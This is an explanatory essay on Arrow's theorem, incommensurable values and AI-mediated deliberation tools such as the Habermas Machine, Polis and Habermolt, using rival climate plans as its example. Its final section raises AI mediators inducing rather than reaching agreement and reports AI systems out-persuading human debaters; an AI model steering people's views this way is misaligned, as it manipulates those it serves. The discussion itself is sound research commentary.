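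This result assumes that developers can adjust each feature of the model's behaviour without affecting the others. That may be roughly true of an answer's length and politeness, but it is false of the climate plans, where the plan that does most to relieve poverty also does least for freedom. The assumption rules out the trade-offs that make it hard to choose between the plans.

### Does Arrow's theorem rule out collective wisdom?

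The political scientist William Riker argued in 1982 that, since different fair rules can pick different winners from the same votes, "the will of the people" has no definite meaning. Arrow's theorem shows that no rule that uses only rankings can meet all five conditions for every set of rankings people could conceivably have. It does not show that groups cannot choose rationally at all, though people often cite it for that claim, which is stronger than Riker's. A rule that fails for some sets of rankings may work well for the ones people actually have.

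Cycles aren't especially common. If many voters rank three options at random, a cycle appears about 9% of the time, and with five options about 25% of the time. In a 2014 review of 265 real elections, Adrian Van Deemen counted 25 cycles. That share probably overstates how common cycles are, since an election with a cycle is more likely to be studied. Even when rules disagree, they may agree about part of the answer. In the five-person example, A wins under the Borda count and B wins under majority voting, but C wins under neither.

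Riker's argument is still correct about the three blocs. Their rankings don't make any one plan humanity's choice, so anyone who claims a mandate for A could claim one equally well for B or C. But the blocs could accept a decision as fair if they had agreed on the procedure before anyone knew which plan it would favour.

More data or computing power would not change the theorem. Arrow assumed that the rule already has everyone's complete and accurate ranking, and he set no limit on its calculations. A computer with eight billion perfect rankings could still end up with the cycle that three blocs produce. Data could show that people's preferences are single-peaked, in which case there was no cycle to resolve. It could also provide evidence about how strongly people feel, but someone would still have to decide how to compare one person's feelings with another's.

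*Individual and Social Welfare* (2022) argues that economists did not need to treat Arrow's theorem as a disturbing paradox, and that doing so convinced many of them that the theory of social welfare was a dead end. The theorem is more useful as a guide to what a collective decision needs besides rankings. A group that compares its members' gains and losses, even roughly, is no longer in the situation Arrow described. It can choose wisely without a rule that works for every conceivable population, as long as it can defend and revise its comparisons.

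Arrow also assumed that each person can rank all the options. The three blocs ranked the plans by adding up each plan's places on two values, which assumes that one place on poverty is worth one place on freedom. Someone who cared equally about all three values and used the same method would get a total of six for every plan, but she might well doubt that the plans are equally good.

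## What if the values themselves have no common measure?

The three plans tie only because each value has the same weight. Plan C comes first if poverty counts double, Plan A if ecosystems do, and Plan B if freedom does. Someone who knew everything about the plans and cared about all three values would still need an exchange rate between them to rank the plans, and many pluralists deny that there is one.

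### Neurath's coal and Berlin's slide rule

Otto Neurath, an Austrian philosopher and economist whose planned economy Hayek opposed, made this point about whole economies. He briefly ran a planning office in Bavaria during the revolution of 1919. He wanted planners to describe each possible plan by its physical effects, such as how long people would work and what housing they would have, and then to choose between the plans as wholes. In one of his examples, a society can save coal if people do more heavy work themselves. Planners who expect solar or water power to replace coal will burn it freely, while those who fear that a later generation will freeze without it will save it and ask people today to work harder. Neurath thought no unit, whether money or hours of labour, could measure the worth of both plans to show which was better.

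The economist Ludwig von Mises objected in 1920 that planners without market prices could not tell which of the many ways of making something were wasteful. This is a serious problem when choosing between copper and aluminium for cables. His objection applies less to the coal, because the people who might freeze are not yet born and can't bid for it.

Isaiah Berlin's *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), his inaugural lecture as a professor at Oxford, is the classic statement of the general case. It attacks the belief that all genuine values must fit together. Berlin argues that in ordinary experience people have to choose between "ends equally ultimate, and claims equally absolute", and cannot satisfy one without sacrificing part of another. Even a single value, such as freedom, can set people against one another. Berlin remarked in a 1962 interview that "freedom for the pike means death to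 the carp", as quoted on the Isaiah Berlin Virtual Library's page about the lecture.

Berlin also thinks people care so much about being free to choose because their ends conflict, and that this freedom would lose its central importance in a world without such conflicts. He blames the belief in a final harmony for some of history's worst crimes, since almost any sacrifice looks justified if it brings perfection closer. This is a good reason to fear people who hold the belief, but it isn't evidence that the belief is false. A monist could also be unsure whether anyone has yet found the right formula.

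The argument from experience is stronger, but it mainly shows that values conflict. As the political theorist George Crowder points out, a monist can admit the conflicts and still claim that one correct formula resolves them all. Berlin denies that such a formula exists. He says that grading all values on one scale would turn moral decision into something "which a slide rule could, in principle, perform". Some people may hope that a planetary computer will do just that, and answering them requires a further argument, which later philosophers have tried to supply.

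Berlin thought that people can still reason about what to choose when values conflict. Crowder had once argued that pluralism leaves such choices undetermined by reason. In *Pluralism and Liberalism*, Berlin and Williams (1994) replied that he had confused two views. They accept that no value prevails over another in every case, but they call it "obviously false" that nobody can say anything reasonable about which should prevail in a particular case. A judge, for example, should usually put justice above loyalty to her friends, but someone who declines to report a friend's trivial offence may be right to put loyalty first. Other people can discuss that person's reasons and come to agree, even without a general rule that ranks the two values.

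### No unit, no comparison, no single right choice

Pluralists and their critics often talk past each other because they use "incommensurable" for different things. It helps to keep three claims apart.

- **No common unit:** there is no unit in which we can measure amounts of both values.
- **No possible comparison:** neither option is better, they aren't equally good, and no other comparison between them holds either.
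- **No single right choice:** reason permits more than one of the options.

Values can be compared even if they have no common measure. In *Hard Choices* (2017), the philosopher Ruth Chang points out that a lifetime's achievement obviously contributes more to a person's well-being than a slice of apple pie, although no unit measures both. We can also say that the pie tastes better with whipped cream, but there may be no unit for saying that it tastes, for example, 1.43 times better.

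The third claim also doesn't imply either of the others. If two designs for a flood wall cost the same and protect the same people equally well, a town can measure and compare them perfectly and still have no single right choice, so it can toss a coin.

Comparing two plans also means comparing them in some respect. Plan B is clearly better than Plan A for freedom from a global authority. It is harder to say which plan is better overall, because the answer depends on what a good future consists of. People who can't agree on that may think they disagree about the plans when they are comparing them in different respects.

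Regret is poor evidence that two options are incomparable. Moral philosophers often treat the feeling that nothing can make up for a loss as a sign of incomparability, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, by Henrik Andersson and Nien-hê Hsieh, gives a counterexample. Someone who prefers two scoops of vanilla ice cream to one of chocolate may still miss the chocolate. She compared the two easily, even though the vanilla did not replace what she gave up.

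### A slightly better Plan A

The best-known argument that the ordinary scale is incomplete is the small-improvement argument. Joseph Raz applied it in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) to a person choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. It applies equally to climate plans.

Suppose a well-informed official studies Plans A and B for years and concludes that neither is better overall. Then a colleague devises Plan A+, which is the same as Plan A except that it leaves every poor household $10 a year better off.

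1. Neither A nor B is better than the other.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B, since $10 a year is too little to settle a choice between such different futures.
4. If A and B were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than B. A+ would then be better than B, which contradicts step 3.
5. So A and B are not equally good, and neither is better.

Katz explains the test with cars in *Incommensurable choices and the problem of moral ignorance*. Someone who can't decide between a Toyota and a Honda may look almost indifferent. If one of two identical Hondas cost a few dollars less, she would easily choose it, but the same discount may not help her choose between the Honda and the Toyota.

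The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject one of the official's judgments. In *The small improvement argument* (2008), Espinoza argues that the official's judgments don't distinguish options that nobody can compare from options whose comparison is merely vague. Ignorance could produce the same pattern of judgments. If two sealed envelopes contain unknown sums, adding a dollar to one won't tell us which to take, although one may contain far more than the other. Philosophers have therefore offered four explanations of the pattern.

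| Explanation | How A and B are related | What complete information would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | one is better, or they are exactly equal, but nobody knows which | the true ranking |
| Vagueness (Broome) | it is neither true nor false that A is better, or that B is | that "better overall" is too imprecise to rank them |
| Incomparability (Raz) | neither is better, they aren't equal, and nothing else relates them | good reasons for each, but no comparison |
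| Parity (Chang) | neither is better and they aren't equal, but they are comparable | that they are on a par |

### Ignorance or vagueness?

Data and AI could help most if ignorance is the reason we can't rank the plans. A true ranking might exist but be too complicated for any person to work out. Some philosophers even argue that one must exist, because the logic of comparative words implies that, of any two things, one is at least as good as the other.

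Chang replies that in some choices we aren't missing any information. If you taste a lemon sorbet and an apple pie, you are the authority on which tastes better to you now. You may judge that neither tastes better, and that adding cream improves the pie without making it better than the sorbet. Likewise, she says, a patient choosing between severe pain for a week and a moderate headache for a year is the authority on which is less painful.

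Chang's examples are convincing about desserts, but nobody has that kind of authority over which climate plan is better for humanity. She argues that the lesson extends to such cases because deciding requires only practical certainty, which is enough confidence given what is at stake. You can be practically certain that you switched off the kitchen light without going home to check. But on her account, practical certainty is harder to reach as the stakes rise, and the stakes of a climate plan are enormous. An official who feels torn should therefore first suspect that she doesn't know enough. She has little reason to think that there is no ranking to find unless she stays torn as the uncertainty shrinks.

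The philosopher John Broome attributes the apparent lack of a common measure to vagueness in the word "better". In *Is incommensurability vagueness?*, Broome (1997) imagines a government that must choose between preserving a stretch of rainforest and opening it to commercial exploitation. We can rank versions of the exploitation policy by how much money they would bring in. Exploitation is better when the benefits are enormous and preservation is better when they are tiny, but somewhere in between, neither seems better.

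Suppose it is false in this middle zone that either policy is better. We would still expect the zone to have blurred edges, with borderline cases near the upper edge where it is false that preservation is better but not false that exploitation is. Broome thinks this slight advantage is enough to make exploitation better, a claim he calls the collapsing principle. But if exploitation is better, the case was not borderline after all. The zone must therefore have sharp edges, so that one extra dollar could move a case out of the zone. The alternative is that the whole zone is vague, and it is neither true nor false there that exploitation is better, just as it may be neither true nor false that a man with thinning hair is bald.

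Broome's argument depends on the collapsing principle, which he defends with the example of a prize. Canberra names its suburbs after great Australians. Suppose it is false that Wye was greater than Exe, but not false that Exe was greater than Wye. The next suburb should obviously be named after Exe, and Broome infers that Exe must have been the greater. But the city might have another reason to choose Exe, since he is the only one of the two who could deserve it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports several published counterexamples to the principle, and Rabinowicz (2009), in *Incommensurability and vagueness*, describes a formal model that includes both vague comparisons and incommensurable options. Broome has a good case that vagueness explains some hard choices, but a weaker case that it explains all of them.

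If he is right about the climate plans, people could make "better overall" more precise, much as a legislature sets the age at which a child becomes an adult. More data on how children develop might narrow the range of sensible ages, but somebody would still have to choose one. Somebody would also have to choose how much weight to give a forest against a family's income.

### Incomparability or parity?

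Raz accepts the small-improvement argument's conclusion that neither option is better and that they are not equal, and he thinks there is nothing more to say about how they compare. His deeper argument is that some values would not be what they are if people could price them. Someone offered money to leave her spouse for a month is normally indignant. Raz thinks that to have a companion at all, a person must refuse to treat companionship and money as exchangeable.

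He doesn't claim that companionship is worth more than any amount of money, since that would imply that everyone who chose money was acting against reason. He thinks they have chosen another kind of life, which may be fulfilling in other ways. Some communities take a similar attitude to land. They see an offer to buy a sacred forest as an insult that a higher price would only make worse, so an economist who recorded their refusal as a very high price would have misunderstood it.

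In Chang's *Against Constitutive Incommensurability or Buying and Selling Friends*, a billionaire offers her a million dollars to end a friendship. She separates whether a friend has to refuse from whether friendship and money are comparable. A person could refuse every such offer because the friendship is better than the money. Chang also objects that Raz's argument makes incommensurability depend on the social conventions a person takes part in. That dependence is less of a problem for a global decision than it sounds, because the decision affects people who live by different conventions. But it means Raz's argument shows more about what the forest means to the community than about whether protecting it is comparable with relieving poverty elsewhere.

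Chang's own explanation is that the options are on a par, which she considers a fourth possibility besides "better", "worse" and "equal". We tend to assume that only those three exist because they are the only ones for lengths and weights, but she argues that values also differ in quality, which makes room for another. Two options are on a par when the difference between them is not zero, as it would be if they were equal, but favours neither. The sorbet and the pie are both delicious, but in such different ways that neither is tastier and they are not equally tasty.

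Parity follows different rules from equality. If A equals B and B equals A+, then A equals A+. But Plan A can be on a par with Plan B, and B on a par with A+, even though A+ is better than A. An official who wrote "about equal" beside both comparisons and then treated them as equalities would wrongly conclude that A and A+ are equally good.

Chang argues that such options are comparable by considering the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Mozart was clearly more creative than some very bad sculptor. Chang then imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly better than the last, that ends with Michelangelo. Chang thinks that such a small step can't make comparable artists incomparable, so Mozart must be comparable with Michelangelo too. Critics answer that this resembles the ancient puzzle of the heap. Removing one grain of sand never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, but removing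 enough grains does. Small steps may add up to incomparability in the same way.

The two accounts also differ about what a person can do next. Raz thinks that good reasons for each option justify choosing either, and that a person's wants can then settle the choice. If you can't compare a pear with a banana, wanting the pear makes it rational to take it. Chang objects that this counts the want twice if it already mattered to the comparison, and changes the question if it didn't. On her view, choosing between incomparable options isn't an exercise of reason. But when options are on a par, a person can commit herself to one and so give herself a new reason to choose it. For example, committing herself to the intellectual excitement of philosophy may give her most reason to become a philosopher instead of a lawyer.

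This is an attractive account of how people shape their own lives, but it is harder to apply to a society. People who commit to a climate plan also commit others who would have chosen differently. Chang says a commitment doesn't need anyone else's recognition, which makes it a strange basis for a decision that binds eight billion people.

### The case for a common measure

Defenders of a common measure can point out that people make supposedly impossible trade-offs every day. Parents drive their children to the beach despite a small risk of death. Many governments make such trade-offs more openly, using a "value of a statistical life" to decide which safety measures to pay for. Economists often estimate this value from wages. If 10,000 workers each accept an extra one-in-10,000 chance of dying for an extra $1,320 in pay, on average one of them dies and together they receive $13.2 million,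 which equals the US Department of Transportation's figure for 2023.

A government that refuses to put a price on life still trades lives for money. Suppose it spends $5 million for every life it saves on the roads but turns down smoke filters that would save a life for $2 million. If it moved $10 million from roads to filters, two more people would die on the roads and five fewer from smoke. In 1995, Tammy Tengs and colleagues examined 500 life-saving measures in the United States. Some saved money, while others cost more than $10 billion for each year of life saved. An explicit price would have exposed such differences, and keeping prices hidden probably led to many avoidable deaths.

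A third argument is that someone who can't rank her options is open to exploitation. Suppose a government has adopted A+. Since A+ is not better than B, the government may switch to B. Since B is not better than A, it may then switch to A. But A+ is better than A, so the government should be willing to pay, say, $1 billion to switch back. It now has the plan it started with and $1 billion less. A government that placed every plan on a single scale could never justify this series of trades.

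Together these arguments make a good case for putting numbers on many public decisions, but they don't show that a single scale of value exists. The comparison between roads and filters works so well because both save lives. It doesn't require weighing lives against anything else, since one way of spending the same money saves more of them.

When two values have no common measure, a choice between them can't show what either was worth before the choice. If a government chooses economic growth worth $50 billion over 10 million hectares of forest, an observer can calculate that it treated a hectare as worth no more than $5,000. But if neither option was better, the government would have been equally justified in choosing the forest, and the observer would then have concluded that a hectare was worth at least $5,000.

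The figure for a statistical life has a similar limit. A worker who accepts $1,320 to take a one-in-10,000 risk of death would not agree to die for $13.2 million. Such figures also depend on what people can afford. In 1995, a chapter prepared for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change drew on estimates in which a death in a rich country counted roughly 15 times as much as one in a poor country, and governments of developing countries protested. Economists could replace those figures with a single worldwide value, and many have argued that they should. But the reason for doing so is that people matter equally, which can't be learned from data on wages.

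Pluralists can accept the demand for openness without accepting a common scale. The government can state publicly that it is giving up 10 million hectares of forest for $50 billion, and explain why, without claiming that a hectare is worth $5,000. Voters can then object to the trade, or notice that the government refused a similar one last year.

### Can a series of trades exploit a pluralist?

The government was permitted but not required to make each trade, so the argument shows only that someone who can't rank her options might lose money. She can avoid this by never accepting an option that is worse than one she has already turned down. After giving up A+ for B, for example, the government must refuse A, because A is worse than A+. Someone who follows this rule can still choose freely between A+ and B, but she can't be led step by step from an option to a worse version of it.

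Broome defends a similar idea. A person who chooses law over music has in effect also rejected any less successful career in music. If one comes up later, she should stay in law unless she repudiates her earlier decision. She might end up worse off if she changes her mind, but so might someone whose preferences are complete.

A drawback of the rule is that two governments with the same information and the same plan might have to answer the same offer differently, because one once turned down A+ and the other was never offered it. The past matters, contrary to what defenders of a single scale will say, because switching plans too often can defeat them. A career succeeds only if someone sticks to it, and a climate plan that takes 50 years to work is worth little to a society that replaces it every five. The main danger is that each newly elected government will feel free to abandon what the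 last one chose, and no rule for a single chooser can prevent that.

Risk raises a problem that philosophers have not solved. Caspar Hare (2010) describes a choice that we can adapt to the climate plans. Suppose A and B are on a par, and A+ and B+ are slightly improved versions of them. One policy leads to A+ if a coin lands heads and B+ if it lands tails. The other leads to B on heads and A on tails. The first policy looks better because it gives the same chances of the same two plans, with each plan improved. But however the coin lands, its result is on a par with the second policy's. Hare would take the first policy, and others disagree. Every climate plan is a gamble, so even a complete theory of parity would leave some disagreement about how to choose.

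### Values as voters

All the problems so far could arise for a single person. The table of climate plans shows how, if we treat each value as a voter who can only rank the plans. Poverty relief ranks them C, B, A. Intact ecosystems rank them A, C, B, and freedom ranks them B, A, C. B then beats A on two of the three values, A beats C on two, and C beats B on two. The official faces the same kind of cycle as the three blocs, even though she knows all the facts and is sure what matters.

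People's preferences do sometimes form such cycles. In 1954, the mathematician Kenneth May asked 62 students to choose between three hypothetical marriage partners who differed in intelligence, looks and wealth. No partner was best in every respect. Seventeen of the students preferred the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first.

Arrow's theorem applies here too, since its proof doesn't depend on the rankings belonging to different people. If the official's method uses only the values' rankings and meets Arrow's conditions, one value must override the others whenever they conflict with it. That comes close to the general priority rule that Berlin and Williams reject.

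She could accept an incomplete ranking of the plans. This fits Raz's view, but Weymark's result about oligarchies shows a possible drawback. If all three values have a veto, she can call one plan better than another only when no value counts against it. She then avoids the cycle, but she can't rank any of the three plans above another.

A more promising approach is to reject the assumption that each value gives only a ranking of the plans. The official knows not only which plan is worse for ecosystems but also whether it would destroy a forest or a few trees. But knowing the size of each effect on its own value isn't enough. Sen showed in 1970 that Arrow's result holds even if every voter reports a detailed score, as long as nobody may compare one voter's scores with another's. So she also has to compare effects across values, at least roughly, for example by judging that lifting a million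 people out of poverty matters more than a trivial loss of freedom.

A pluralist can make such judgments and avoid the theorem's conclusion if they deny only that values share a common unit, but not if they deny that different values are ever comparable. The stronger denial, which is also less plausible, would mean that even a single person couldn't reason about the plans at all.

### What remains possible

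Sen's partial rankings can help here too. Suppose Plan A scores 8 for ecosystems and 4 for poverty relief, Plan B scores 4 and 8, and freedom is not at stake. Suppose also that the official can say only that ecosystems deserve between 40% and 60% of the weight. As that weight rises, Plan A's average rises from 5.6 to 6.4 and Plan B's falls from 6.4 to 5.6, so neither plan is better at every permitted weight. If A's poverty score rose to 4.5, A would still trail B when ecosystems get 40% of the weight. If it rose to 6, A would be ahead at every permitted weight. Another plan that scored 3 on both would lose to A and B whatever the weights.

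These numbers are only a model, and many pluralists distrust such precise scores. But the example shows why incommensurability prevents fewer decisions than people on both sides often suppose. It creates a zone in which small differences don't settle the choice. Outside that zone, comparisons can be clear, and research can move a decision out of it. If better models showed that Plan A should have scored 6 for poverty, the official would know which plan to choose.

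A decision-maker can easily reject a plan that is worse than another on every value, but she has to be careful with plans that are merely "not worse". Suppose one plan saves coral reefs and another saves rainforest, and the two are on a par for ecosystems. Chang points out that the first plan isn't necessarily better overall even if it also raises incomes slightly more, because a small advantage in income may not settle a choice between options that are otherwise on a par.

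Several plans may survive. If a choice is justified only when the option is at least as good as every alternative, the official can't justify any of them. Sen proposed a weaker standard, which requires only that no alternative be better. The official can then choose any surviving plan and give her reasons, as long as she doesn't claim that they rule out the others. In a 1913 essay, Neurath called it "pseudorationalism" to insist that reasoning always yields one answer, and he thought that people who had honestly run out of reasons could draw lots.

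Drawing lots suits some choices better than others, and there are often more reasons to consider before anyone needs to do it. Elizabeth Anderson considers a person who can save her dying mother only by giving up a friendship. She argues that in ordinary moral thinking, we ask what the person owes to her mother and to her friend, rather than which of them has more value overall. A government could likewise ask what it owes to people whose islands its own emissions will flood. The answer may rule out a plan that no comparison of values had ruled out. Where it doesn't, two people who know all the same facts could choose different plans without either being mistaken, and they would still have to live under the same one.

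## Can AI-assisted discussion find agreement that counting votes cannot?

A vote counts people's rankings as they are, but discussion beforehand can change them. Someone may learn that something she believed is false, or hear a reason that changes her mind about what matters. A group may find that it disagrees about less than it thought, or come up with an option nobody had proposed.

A new option can break a deadlock even if nobody's values change. Suppose that, in the example of the three blocs whose rankings formed a cycle, opponents of Plan C explain that they object to a single authority controlling the cooling, and somebody proposes that several governments share control. If this moves Plan C ahead of Plan A on freedom, and each bloc adds up places as before, the poverty and ecosystems bloc still ranks C first. The poverty and freedom bloc now ranks C level with B, and the ecosystems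 and freedom bloc ranks all three plans equally. No bloc prefers another plan to C, so the cycle is gone.

Discussion also seems to make cycles less likely. In 2013, Christian List and colleagues reported on deliberative polls, in which a random sample of people read balanced briefings, discuss an issue in small groups and then answer a survey. Participants' rankings moved closer to the single-peaked pattern that rules out cycles, mainly on issues that had received little public attention.

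Public discussion has helped to settle at least one conflict of values. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how the United States changed its system for allocating donated kidneys. The old system considered how long patients had waited and how many years of life they could expect to gain. Critics asked whether this was fair to older people and whether it allowed for medical urgency. Doctors and patient groups widely praised the new formula, which weighs ten variables, but it took 20 years and many rounds of public consultation to develop.

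### Fishkin's trilemma

Slowness is part of a wider problem, which the political scientist James Fishkin calls a trilemma. A democracy should give everyone's voice equal weight, include as many people as possible, and have them think carefully about the issues. Institutions that achieve two of these goals tend to fall short on the third. A national vote is equal and inclusive, but voters may not have discussed the issues. Online forums let many people argue, but organised interests can dominate them. A deliberative poll combines equal voices with careful discussion, but usually includes only a few hundred people.

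AI-mediated deliberation is group discussion in which an AI system summarises views, drafts joint statements or moderates. It might ease the trilemma because an LLM can read far more opinions than a human mediator can.

### The Habermas Machine

The most closely studied example is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested on 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Its name refers to Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who made free public argument central to his theory of democracy. A group of about five people considers a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and the process takes about 15 minutes:

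1. Each person privately writes a short opinion, with reasons.
2. An LLM reads the opinions and drafts many candidate statements of what the group might agree on.
3. A second LLM predicts, from each person's opinion, how that person would rank the candidates.
4. The system treats these predicted rankings as ballots and holds a simulated election.
5. The participants rank the leading statements themselves, then privately write critiques of the winner.
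6. The system drafts revised statements in the light of the critiques and holds another election. The participants rank the results, and finally choose between the first winner and the revised one.

The machine therefore still counts votes. It uses a rule that near-duplicates can't distort, which avoids the problem that paraphrases caused under the Borda count. An earlier version from 2022 instead added up how much each person would agree with a statement, so it had to compare how strongly different people felt. Compared with an ordinary vote, the machine adds many new options and a chance to object to the winner before the final choice.

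To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers trained one member of each of 75 groups to mediate and paid them a bonus for every statement the group preferred. The other members chose the machine's statement 56% of the time. This is a modest lead over amateurs, and the comparison left out the critiques. In other groups, where the machine revised its statements after members critiqued them, people preferred the revised version 64% to 68% of the time. A further experiment suggested that people weren't just rewarding their own effort in writing critiques, since they ranked revisions higher when the machine had seen their critiques than when it hadn't.

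The groups also ended less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of people on each side of a question, so a group of five that splits three to two scores 20, and one that splits four to one scores 60. The average score rose by about eight points, which is what would happen if one person joined the majority in one of every five such groups and nobody else changed sides. In one set of groups, the share that was unanimous rose from 23% to 39%.

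Simply reading one another's opinions had no such effect. But groups seemed to converge in a similar way when they had preferred the human mediator's statement, so mediation in general may cause the convergence. AI would then matter mainly because it is faster and cheaper than a human mediator.

A mediator could also produce agreement by ignoring the minority. To check for this, the researchers used software to place each opinion and statement on a line between the two sides. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average. They had 29% of the influence on the first statements and 36% on the revised ones, so their critiques changed the text. People's views still moved toward the majority more often than toward the minority. Outside raters saw no clear difference between the machine's statements and those of human mediators in whether they included the minority view.

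The researchers then held a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the British population. All the groups discussed the same nine questions, and on five of them opinion tended to shift in the same direction across groups. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit didn't change, which suggests that the method works less well where people have already taken sides.

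None of these statements was binding. People who know that a binding statement would close their local hospital may bargain harder or misstate their opinions to sway the result. The machine also doesn't check facts, and the assembly heard no experts. Some people might not take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (Sharoff, 2026) cites a study of 1,850 Germans, who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it.

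No one has shown that the results hold for large groups, either. In the 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would draft a statement of common ground at each table, then across the tables in each cluster of ten, and finally across the ten clusters. Participants could check the statement at every level. But if 10% of the residents shared an unpopular view and were spread evenly, each would sit with nine people who disagreed, and the view could disappear in the first round.

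### Other ways to organise the discussion

Polis, an online platform, produces a map of opinion instead of a joint statement. Participants submit short statements and vote on one another's, but can't reply. The software groups people who vote alike and highlights statements that every group supports. In 2015, a Taiwanese public consultation called vTaiwan used Polis to discuss how to regulate Uber. Participants divided into supporters and opponents of Uber, but both groups supported some of the same proposals, including one to use the occasion to improve the taxi industry. The government drew on the results when it wrote its rules.

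In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project used Polis to ask about 1,000 Americans what principles an AI chatbot should follow, a project they called Collective Constitutional AI. They trained a model on the principles that won broad support. In tests, it showed less social bias than a model trained on Anthropic's own principles and was about as capable. But the project left out statements that divided groups of participants, including one that put the common good before individual rights and another that put individual liberty before collective welfare. The principles therefore didn't settle one of the conflicts on which a chatbot might most need guidance.

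Generative social choice, which Sara Fish and colleagues introduced in 2023, tries to represent divided opinion fairly. An LLM writes a small set of statements, and the method assigns each person to one of them. With 100 people and five statements, each statement stands for 20 people. The method guarantees that no group of 20 would all rate some missing statement, for example, four out of five or higher while all rating their assigned statements below four. Smaller groups don't get this guarantee, so a view that only five of the 100 people share may be left out. The proof assumes that the LLM writes the best possible statements and predicts people's ratings perfectly. In a test with five statements about how far chatbots should adapt to their users, 93 of 100 participants felt mostly or perfectly represented.

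Habermolt, a public website, does the most to save people's time. An AI agent interviews each user, stores what it learns, and then joins discussions while the user is away (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026, *HABERMOLT*). The agents write opinions and candidate statements, then rank the statements to choose a winner. Users can correct their agent's work at any time, but only 8 of the 91 users whose opinions came through the site's own agents had ever changed one. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase, so the agents may have relied more on the habits of LLMs than on their users' views. Opinions that agents wrote after interviewing their users on the topic were more varied, though there were only 33.

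Delegation also gives up much of the expected benefit of discussion. Low and colleagues acknowledge that deliberation is valuable partly because it changes people's views, and that absent users can change theirs only if they happen to read the results. The agents could therefore agree on Plan C while their users still oppose it.

Waves, a €1 million trial run by the British think tank Demos and its partners, keeps people talking to one another. According to Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop*, over 1,200 residents of the London borough of Camden first said what would matter most to them if they needed social care. A group of 41 then discussed it in three online sessions, partly without human facilitators. Between 83% and 93% of them felt able to share their ideas in the sessions without facilitators, but some quieter people hardly spoke. Participants also wanted to see one another,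 which supports the worry that something is lost when people communicate only through a machine. *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should strengthen the relationships on which democratic participation depends.

| Design | Scale | Result | What happens to remaining disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habermas Machine | 5,734 people, mostly in groups of five | one joint statement | the statement can mention it, with extra weight for critics |
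| Polis in Taiwan | open to anyone online | a map of opinion groups and shared proposals | the map shows it |
| Collective Constitutional AI | about 1,000 people | principles for training a chatbot | the principles leave it out |
| Generative social choice | 100 people in the test | several statements | large groups each get a statement |
| Habermolt | 159 agents in 140 discussions | one statement that can change at any time | users can edit, and agents can propose rival statements |
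| Waves in Camden | over 1,200 people, then 41 | still in progress in January 2026 | ideas go back to all residents, then to the smaller group |

Polis and generative social choice preserve disagreement best, but somebody else must decide what to do about it. For example, a government that receives five fair statements about the climate still has to choose a plan.

### Agreement on what?

A system that searches for the most widely acceptable wording may find statements that avoid the dispute. Almost everyone would probably endorse "We should relieve poverty, protect ecosystems and keep any new authority accountable", but that statement wouldn't help anyone choose between Plans A, B and C.

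Habermolt provides some evidence that vague statements can win support. Low and colleagues used two AI judges to compare ten ways of producing a joint statement. The site's usual method produced the statements that best represented the agents' views, but the judges scored them only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how easily a policymaker could act on them. Asking an LLM to be specific instead raised the scores to 3.9 and 2.9. One judge rated these more specific statements much less representative, while the other rated them only slightly less so. The comparison covered just ten discussions, so it gives only a rough idea of how much support a clear proposal must give up.

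After two-thirds of the discussions in the Habermas Machine experiments, participants said the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original opinion did, so they evidently didn't find the machine's statements empty. But the groups were small, and in the 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues accept that seeking endorsement from much larger groups might produce short, bland statements.

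Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, makes the more basic objection that the machine is built on the assumption that deliberation must produce agreement. Because it always returns a statement, a group can't end by recognising that its members' positions are irreconcilable. He thinks this misreads Habermas, who asks people to be open to agreement but called consensus itself "unattainable" in 2022. Participants also write and rate alone, so they never have to justify themselves to one another.

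Volpe (2025), in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, also uses Habermas's theory to criticise the machine. Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, summarises Volpe's argument as being that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's autonomy in communicating, which requires that they can contest how a system represents them. They can do this in the critique stage, but only once, and a participant can't stop the group from adopting a statement that misrepresents her.

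The political theorist Chantal Mouffe rejects the goal of consensus. In her view, which she calls agonism, conflict is a permanent part of politics and every consensus excludes somebody. She thinks good institutions let opponents fight as legitimate adversaries without pretending to have reconciled them. Value pluralism gives her view some support, because if two ultimate values conflict in a particular case, a statement that pleases everyone may have left the conflict out. But people can accept a compromise while knowing what they are giving up, so agreement doesn't always hide a loss.

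Tessler and colleagues reply that common ground can include a clear account of what people disagree about. A mediator could write that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another, giving the group an agenda for a later vote or negotiation. A fair process might also lead participants to accept an outcome they dislike. Zaghouani suggests requiring every draft to include a line naming the value conflicts it leaves unresolved. On the climate plans, the line might read, "We all want governments to share control of any cooling, but we disagree about how much income growth an intact forest is worth."

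This reply shows that an AI mediator can acknowledge conflict, but the existing machine might not choose such a statement, because it selects statements people are likely to endorse and they may prefer to read that they agree. Designers would have to require the mediator to state the conflict, and then test whether both sides thought the description was correct.

### Agreement reached and agreement induced

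An AI mediator that can write convincingly for everyone could also argue convincingly for one side. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (June 2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that AI systems moved people's views on British policy 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters did. Among people who at first opposed the position being argued, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to human persuaders.

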